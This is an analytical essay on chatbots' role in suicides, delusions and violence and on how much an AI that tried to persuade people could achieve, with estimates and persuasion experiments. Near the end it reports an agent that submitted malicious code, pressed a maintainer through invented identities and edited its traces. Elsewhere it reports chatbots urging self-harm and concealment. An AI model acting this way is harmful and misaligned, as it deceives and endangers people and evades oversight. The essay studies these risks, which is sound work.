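GPT-4o did much better in the test than in the original transcripts, most of which it had written. The researchers had picked conversations that went wrong, so a second attempt was likely to go better. The test also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and its hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. The fairest comparison is therefore between the models tested. GPT-5.4 was far safer than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 was worse.

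Given the same messages, one model endorsed delusions 1% of the time and another 62%. This is good evidence that replies depend on the model as well as on what users write. It isn't evidence that safer replies prevent drastic action, because no user read these replies.

Replies were still worse in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Failing to discourage an act is less serious than urging it, but the increase matters because in the worst cases involving ChatGPT, users had often been talking to it for months.

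The results for violence come from only four people's conversations. The judge model might also favour other OpenAI models, and both OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

### People already ill and people with no known history

Știrile ProTV reports that many researchers think AI is unlikely to cause delusions in people who weren't already vulnerable. Hamilton Morrin, the psychiatrist who reviewed 20 press accounts, considers the question open. The Vanderbilt records suggest that chatbots mostly worsen existing problems. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, reports that in 18 of the 28 cases the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and that in just three it had triggered symptoms in someone who had none.

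Other reports describe people who had seemed well. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). More than 60% of the Human Line Project's members reportedly had no history of mental illness, and Torres and his mother said he had none either.

These accounts may describe many of the same people. According to Lee, first episodes made up 61% of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, compared with 17.6% of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. Someone in a first episode has no earlier history of psychosis, but the illness may have been developing before anyone noticed.

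Base rates also predict stories like these. If chatbots had no effect, about 4,100 of 800 million users would still have a first episode each week. Many of them would have seemed healthy a few months earlier, and some would have spent those months talking to ChatGPT.

Kwame McKenzie, a psychiatrist quoted by Știrile ProTV, thinks that people in the early stages of psychosis may be at greater risk from chatbots, and notes that many people with early signs never develop the illness. If one of them would not have developed psychosis without a chatbot, the case is still attributable to the chatbot, however vulnerable the person was.

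Neither hospital study can show how often this happens. The researchers didn't compare chatbot users with similar people who had never used one, or test whether psychosis had become more common since ChatGPT came out. Søren Østergaard, who led the Danish study, agrees that causation needs more research, but he argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, Dupré reports in *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*. His caution is sensible, since patients lose little by avoiding long conversations with a chatbot. No comparable study of suicides appears to exist.

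### How many of the known cases are attributable

Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases in an exposed group are attributable without knowing which ones they are:

attributable share = (R − 1) / R

Here R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If a chatbot's urging doubled the chance that a suicidal person would act, half of the deaths that followed urging would be attributable to the urging. If it raised the chance by 5%, fewer than one in 20 would be. Nobody has measured R for urging, so the only option is to judge the ten known cases one at a time.

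Three of the cases look attributable to the chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to visit a woman who was only a chatbot character. Torres changed his drugs in ways ChatGPT had proposed. Jonathan Gavalas, if his father's account is accurate, went to the airport on a mission Gemini had invented, though it is harder to judge whether his suicide is attributable to Gemini.

Chail, by contrast, already had his plan and his crossbow when he joined Replika. He would probably have gone to Windsor or Sandringham without the chatbot, though perhaps on a different day.

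The other six cases are uncertain. OpenAI says Raine had been suicidal for years, but he allegedly wanted his family to find a sign of his plans, and ChatGPT told him to hide it. Bowen Wan had her own reasons for cutting her medicine, yet she raised worries about it at least 158 times, which suggests a firm warning might have stopped her. Too little is known about Madison, Shamblin, Sewell Setzer and the Belgian user of Chai to say how they would have fared without a chatbot.

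On this reading, between three and nine of the ten cases are attributable to the chatbot. The range can't be applied to undiscovered cases, where the share could well be lower, because families and reporters are more likely to notice a case in which the chatbot's role looks decisive.

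## Whether the low rate limits an AI that tries to persuade

Chatbots have probably moved a few people to drastic acts they would not otherwise have taken, but on the present evidence neither the chatbots nor their makers were aiming at those acts. Some people treat the small number of cases as evidence of how little an AI could achieve if it did try. Their argument from rarity goes like this:

1. More than a billion people talk to chatbots, many of them at length.
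2. Very few of them take drastic action at a chatbot's urging.
3. That rate indicates what an AI that tried to persuade people could achieve.
4. So conversation gives an AI little leverage over what people do.

There are probably no few sentences that would make an ordinary person commit violence, or at least none that are easy to stumble on. ChatGPT alone handles billions of messages a week, so chatbots should have produced such sentences by chance many times, and the results would be hard to miss. But the low rate doesn't rule out persuasion through weeks of planned effort aimed at one person, because chatbots would hardly ever do that by chance.

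### How many people a chatbot has urged

The number of users is right, but most of them are poor evidence that people resist persuasion. Someone who asks for help with an email, for example, hasn't had to resist anything. The relevant number is how many people chatbots have urged towards a drastic act, which nobody knows.

The estimated 40 to 600 drastic acts a year at a chatbot's urging would be reassuring if chatbots urge many people on and nearly all refuse, but alarming if they urge very few and a fair share comply.

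The claim that few users take drastic action is better supported. Even at the top of the estimated range, the rate is about 1 in 2 million a year, though dangerous changes to medication could be much more common. But an AI pursuing a goal might only need people to post a message, send money or approve software. Such acts seldom look drastic, and a count of attacks and suicides would not include them. Smaller acts, such as the regretted messages found in Anthropic's scan, are certainly more common.

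### What a persuader would do differently

The weakest step in this argument is inferring what an AI that tries to persuade could do from what chatbots have done. A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade mostly follows the user's lead. Chail's Replika companion encouraged his plan to kill the Queen when he mentioned it, but nothing suggests that it would have raised the subject itself. An AI that was trying to persuade would return to the subject, remember which approaches had worked and prepare the user for what his family would say.

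Developers also train chatbots to discourage harm, so the low rate partly reflects that training. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of its replies when Moore and colleagues tested it on real conversations. An operator with other aims may be able to make the same kind of model behave differently. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary of research by the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathic and coercive arguments when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergent Persuasion* that many models comply with such requests. These results are about whether a model will try to persuade and don't show whether anyone would be convinced.

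Finally, a chatbot talks to whoever opens the app, while human persuaders often choose their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams, most of them trafficked into the job. The scammers build a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steer the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Early on, they find out how much money each person has and how lonely, responsive and trusting they are. They drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

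Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Handing over one's savings is drastic action, so these scams are strong evidence that text conversations can lead people to it when the persuader has a plan and picks the right people. The scams also operate on a large scale, and criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The business is profitable even though the share of people who fall for the first "wrong number" message may well be tiny.

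These scams are an imperfect comparison, partly because humans run them. The scammers use ChatGPT to translate and draft messages, but they leave the final stage to their most skilled staff. The victims also think they are making a good investment, and it is presumably much easier to get someone to do a disastrous thing that looks sensible than to get them to attack a stranger.

Selecting susceptible people raises the success rate per conversation, but it doesn't make more people susceptible. A scammer with time for only 50 conversations gains a great deal from choosing the right people. An AI that talks to a billion people is already in contact with most of the susceptible ones, so selection would only help it decide where to spend more effort.

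### Unreliable recruits

A sceptic can reply that even the known cases overstate what chatbots can get people to do. In many of them, the user's own delusion shaped the act. Chail already thought of himself as a Sith assassin, and his chatbot approved. The acts also often failed. Chail dropped his crossbow, Gavalas came home from the airport and Wongbandue never reached New York. None of the acts benefited the chatbot or its maker. If the people chatbots persuade most easily are also the least able to carry out a plan, they would be of little use to an AI that needed dependable help.

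Some of the best support for this side comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who found AI highly persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. They add that settled attitudes and limited attention have historically made it hard to change many people's opinions for long, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

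They don't discuss the chatbot cases, but a sceptic could use those cases to take the point further. ChatGPT had plenty of attention from Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours with it in three weeks and believed much of what it told him. Yet all he did at its urging was write to security experts and government agencies. If that much attention and a shared delusion led only to letters, a persuader with ten minutes of a healthy person's time should expect to achieve very little.

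This reply is strong but incomplete. Several acts failed because the chatbot had made up the situation. Gavalas, for example, was waiting for a truck that didn't exist, so he couldn't have succeeded however closely he followed instructions. An AI using persuasion to achieve a real aim would send people to places that exist.

Bowen Wan's case also doesn't easily fit the picture of a deluded and incompetent recruit. No report describes her as delusional, and she allegedly followed ChatGPT's schedule for weeks despite her worries. But the act involved her own medicine, and she had her own reasons for wanting to do it, so her case doesn't show that a chatbot could have got her to harm someone else.

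### Multiplying by 1.2 billion users

The counter-argument is that even if hardly anyone complied, an AI with enough users could still find some who would. With 1.2 billion users, a yearly rate of 1 in 10 million would mean 120 people a year, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 12,000. The AI wouldn't need to know in advance who was susceptible, because it could try everyone and work with the few who responded.

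The smaller figure is within the range estimated from known cases. The larger one is 20 times the top of that range, so it would require either far more hidden cases or a big increase from deliberate effort. Both figures also include acts that would be useless to a persuader. The quantity that matters is:

useful acts a year = users × yearly rate × gain from deliberate effort × share of acts that serve the goal

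The gain is the rate at which people act when the AI tries to persuade them, divided by the rate when it doesn't. The table shows a worked example in which the last two values are invented.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | OpenAI's weekly count |
| Yearly rate without deliberate effort | 1 in 10 million | Known cases, adjusted for missed ones; could be five times higher or three times lower |
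| Gain from deliberate effort | 10 | Unmeasured for drastic acts |
| Share of acts that serve the goal | 1% | Unmeasured |
| **Useful acts a year** | **12** | |

Strictly, the yearly rate should leave out people who would have acted anyway, which would lower the result.

The estimate depends heavily on the two unmeasured factors. A gain of 2 and a useful share of 0.1% give one act every four years, while a gain of 100 and a useful share of 10% give 1,200 a year. Any claim that the danger is negligible or severe therefore relies on a guess about these two numbers.

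The ten known cases are too few to estimate the useful share well. None clearly served a goal of the chatbot or its maker, but a sample of ten would quite often include no useful acts even if the true share were 10%. The share could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A persuader would also choose the act instead of accepting whatever the user had in mind. That should raise the useful share but lower the gain, because people comply more readily with things they already half want to do.

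The user figure also applies only to a system that talks to all of ChatGPT's users, such as the model behind ChatGPT itself. A criminal whose chatbot reaches a million people would have to multiply the rate by a million instead. The people who responded would be scattered around the world, which is fine if the goal needs anyone who can open a bank account but useless if it needs a particular official. If an AI needed help from any one of 1,000 specific people, it would succeed about once in a thousand years at the same base rate and a gain of 10. Reaching more users wouldn't help with that kind of goal, so success would depend on how much the AI could achieve by focusing its effort on one chosen person.

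### Experiments with deliberate persuasion

Experiments can measure how much an AI's attempts at persuasion increase the rate at which people take small actions. Much of the earlier research studied opinions instead. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. More recent experiments have asked people to do something.

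In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 paid online participants hold a text conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes. A program assigned each person at random to one of three partners:

- Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to raise money for Save the Children by explaining what a donation achieves (1,528 people)
- one of 18 professional canvassers raising money for the same charity (1,019 people)
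- a chatbot discussing a neutral topic (341 people)

The participants didn't know whether their partner was human. Afterwards, each of them could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

The canvassers were a serious test because they came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

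People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more on average than those who had the neutral chat (95% interval 16.6p to 26.0p). People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5p to 11.6p). Claude's advantage over the canvassers came partly from a 6 percentage point higher share of people giving something. The larger difference was among donors, who gave 12.9 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser.

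The neutral chat is an undirected conversation, so this comparison is close to the gain in the formula. The same sort of program had a clear effect on the same sort of people when it had a goal. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, but could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

In the other three experiments, which were about British policy, AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, mainly because it wrote so much so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Ordinary chatbots already write at full speed, so an operator who gave one a goal would gain nothing more from speed.

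In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and try to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. Donations to the group behind the petition rose by 8p. Participants could also raise money for the group by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but persuasion added only about two clicks, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

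The most useful finding here is that the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who had already supported the petition, whereas the effect on opinions was concentrated among those who hadn't. Chail fits this pattern, since he had his plan before he found a chatbot to approve it. If the pattern holds for drastic acts, a persuader would do best with people already inclined to act, and there may not be many of them.

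The same study found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. Packing a conversation with facts changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get signatures. An AI's success at changing opinions is therefore poor evidence that it can get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay their participants, so they suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage at all. That would be a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but a popular chatbot already has people's attention, and many of them pay to use it.

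A third group, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that results vary with the subject. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it talk to people in Britain, the United States and India, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. In conversations about investing, the AI made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. On public policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. On health supplements, it had no significant effect on either act the researchers measured.

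Some participants talked to a version told to manipulate them, for example by appealing to fear or guilt. It used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. The added instructions made no significant difference to any of the behavioural outcomes. Having a goal seems to have mattered more than being told to manipulate, at least in a single conversation with modest stakes.

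All these conversations were short, while the chatbot cases often took weeks. Gressel and colleagues ran a longer test in which 22 volunteers texted two partners every day for a week, believing that both were human. One was an AI agent that added typos and delays to its messages. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human with 18%.

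That is roughly ten people against four. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI is better at this than real scammers. But it suggests that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and get a small favour out of it, which resembles the early stages of the scam.

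### How far a donation is from a drastic act

Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes earlier is very easy, and donors could lose at most £1. Most people admire the cause, nobody tried to talk the donors out of giving, and they could donate without leaving the page. By contrast, someone who takes drastic action can lose their life or their freedom. The action often takes days, and other people may try to prevent it, as Wongbandue's family did.

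The result can't be applied directly to drastic acts. If deliberate persuasion raised the share of people who took any given act by 20 percentage points, then 240 million more of the 1.2 billion users would commit drastic acts, which is absurd. The percentage-point increase must be smaller for acts that hardly anyone is willing to commit in the first place.

It makes more sense to suppose that persuasion multiplies the odds of an act. If, in a hypothetical case, it raised signatures on a petition from 20% to 40%, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.7. Applying that factor to a yearly rate of 1 in 10 million would raise the number of people from 120 to about 320 a year. This estimate is more believable, but the same factor may not apply to both kinds of act. It could be close to 1 for violence, because people have strong reasons to refuse, or much larger than 2.7, because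 a chatbot could try to persuade someone for months instead of seven minutes.

A persuader might work up to a drastic action in stages, getting agreement to something small and then asking for more. In the petition study, a method of this kind called commitment escalation raised signatures by 20.6 percentage points. But people can stop at any stage. If half dropped out at each of ten stages, about 1 in 1,000 would reach the end. The dropout rate might fall along the way, as the people who were left became more committed. This sometimes seems to happen in the scams, where victims see small fake profits, which they can often withdraw, before scammers press them for larger sums.

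Experiments won't settle this for drastic acts. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low partly because causing real harm in a study would be indefensible. Evidence on more serious acts has to come from scams, accidents and court cases, where the people the persuader talked to weren't chosen at random.

### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a real person to do something that would have helped it complete a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

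In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

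The most important difference from the chatbot cases, for the argument from rarity, is that this agent had a goal, selected a person who could help and changed its approach when it met resistance. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence at a hard task, which an error in the instructions had sometimes made look impossible by legitimate means. AISI can't tell to what extent the agent thought the people were part of a fictional test.

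The refusal is weak evidence for the sceptic. Maintainers are supposed to be suspicious of strangers' code, so this was a difficult target, and we can't infer much from one refusal about how the next hundred maintainers would respond. AISI says that in several of the 19 cases, the agent would have succeeded if not for human vigilance.

A bigger problem for the argument from rarity is that a harmful act can be routine. Software maintainers routinely approve code changes, and approving a malicious one could do grave harm. A maintainer could be fooled into doing so without being deluded, lonely or willing to hurt anybody. The yearly number of suicides and attacks therefore can't be used to estimate how often people could be fooled into acts like that.

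### Users who post on behalf of a chatbot persona

The known drastic acts did not benefit any chatbot, but some less drastic ones might have. In the forum post *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes a pattern she found by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of user accounts on Reddit and other sites. Starting in spring 2025, many users announced that their chatbot, nearly always ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a conscious persona. They began posting the persona's messages and stopped posting about their earlier interests.

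Many went on to larger projects. They circulated prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions that would let someone recreate their own. They founded forums, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. In some cases, the personas exchanged long messages with each other while their users did little more than copy and paste. Lopez thought most of these users had not seemed the type to take up such a project. Heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among them.

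The pattern faded after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Users who had grown attached to the model campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. This reversal is perhaps the clearest success in Lopez's account. But people also complain when a company discontinues their favourite shampoo, so the campaign doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o planned to bring it about.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites that spread through their users. She takes seriously the possibility that some of the behaviour is deliberate, but thinks it most likely that the pattern is mostly unintended. Selection could produce much the same pattern without any intent. Chatbots generate a huge variety of characters, and a search of Reddit finds only those whose users post about them, whether or not any of the characters has a goal.

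One reader commented that Lopez had paid too little attention to what the users believed. If they thought a conscious being was in trouble, the reader argued, posting on its behalf was misguided altruism and easy to understand. Lopez replied that many were also acting out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged, and that a parasite is still a parasite when its host means well. The two accounts are compatible, but the reader's better fits the cases of drastic action, where people mostly did what would have made sense if their beliefs had been true.

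These cases suggest that the useful share in the formula could be high when the act takes little effort. If a system's goal were to spread certain text, nearly everything these users did would serve that goal. The cases are much weaker evidence about drastic acts, since posting strange manifestos takes little effort and is easy to stop. Lopez also doesn't say how many users were involved, so we can't calculate a rate from her post.

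*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, argues that comparing personas to parasites should yield predictions. One natural prediction is that personas that ruin their users should spread less, because someone in hospital or prison can't post. If so, the personas that spread furthest would tend to be those that ask for time and devotion, and the drastic cases would be unrepresentative of what chatbots get people to do.

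*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, another forum post, treats such cases as an early sign of AI's growing ability to persuade. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers. The post argues that this makes each generation more persuasive, because people tend to choose the more persuasive answer when a question has no clear right one. The author expects AI to surpass everyone at persuasion well before it does so at harder tasks such as AI research.

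The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a steady rise in harm is mixed. In Anthropic's own test, its preference model, which grades replies during training, neither favoured nor penalised disempowering replies. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 the same conversations, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often.

A chatbot that flatters people less in ordinary use could still be better at persuading them when someone gives it a goal. The Claude model that outperformed professional fundraisers in 2026 was not built for fundraising, and none of the known deaths or attacks involved Claude. Developers could nearly eliminate such cases while their models became steadily better at deliberate persuasion.
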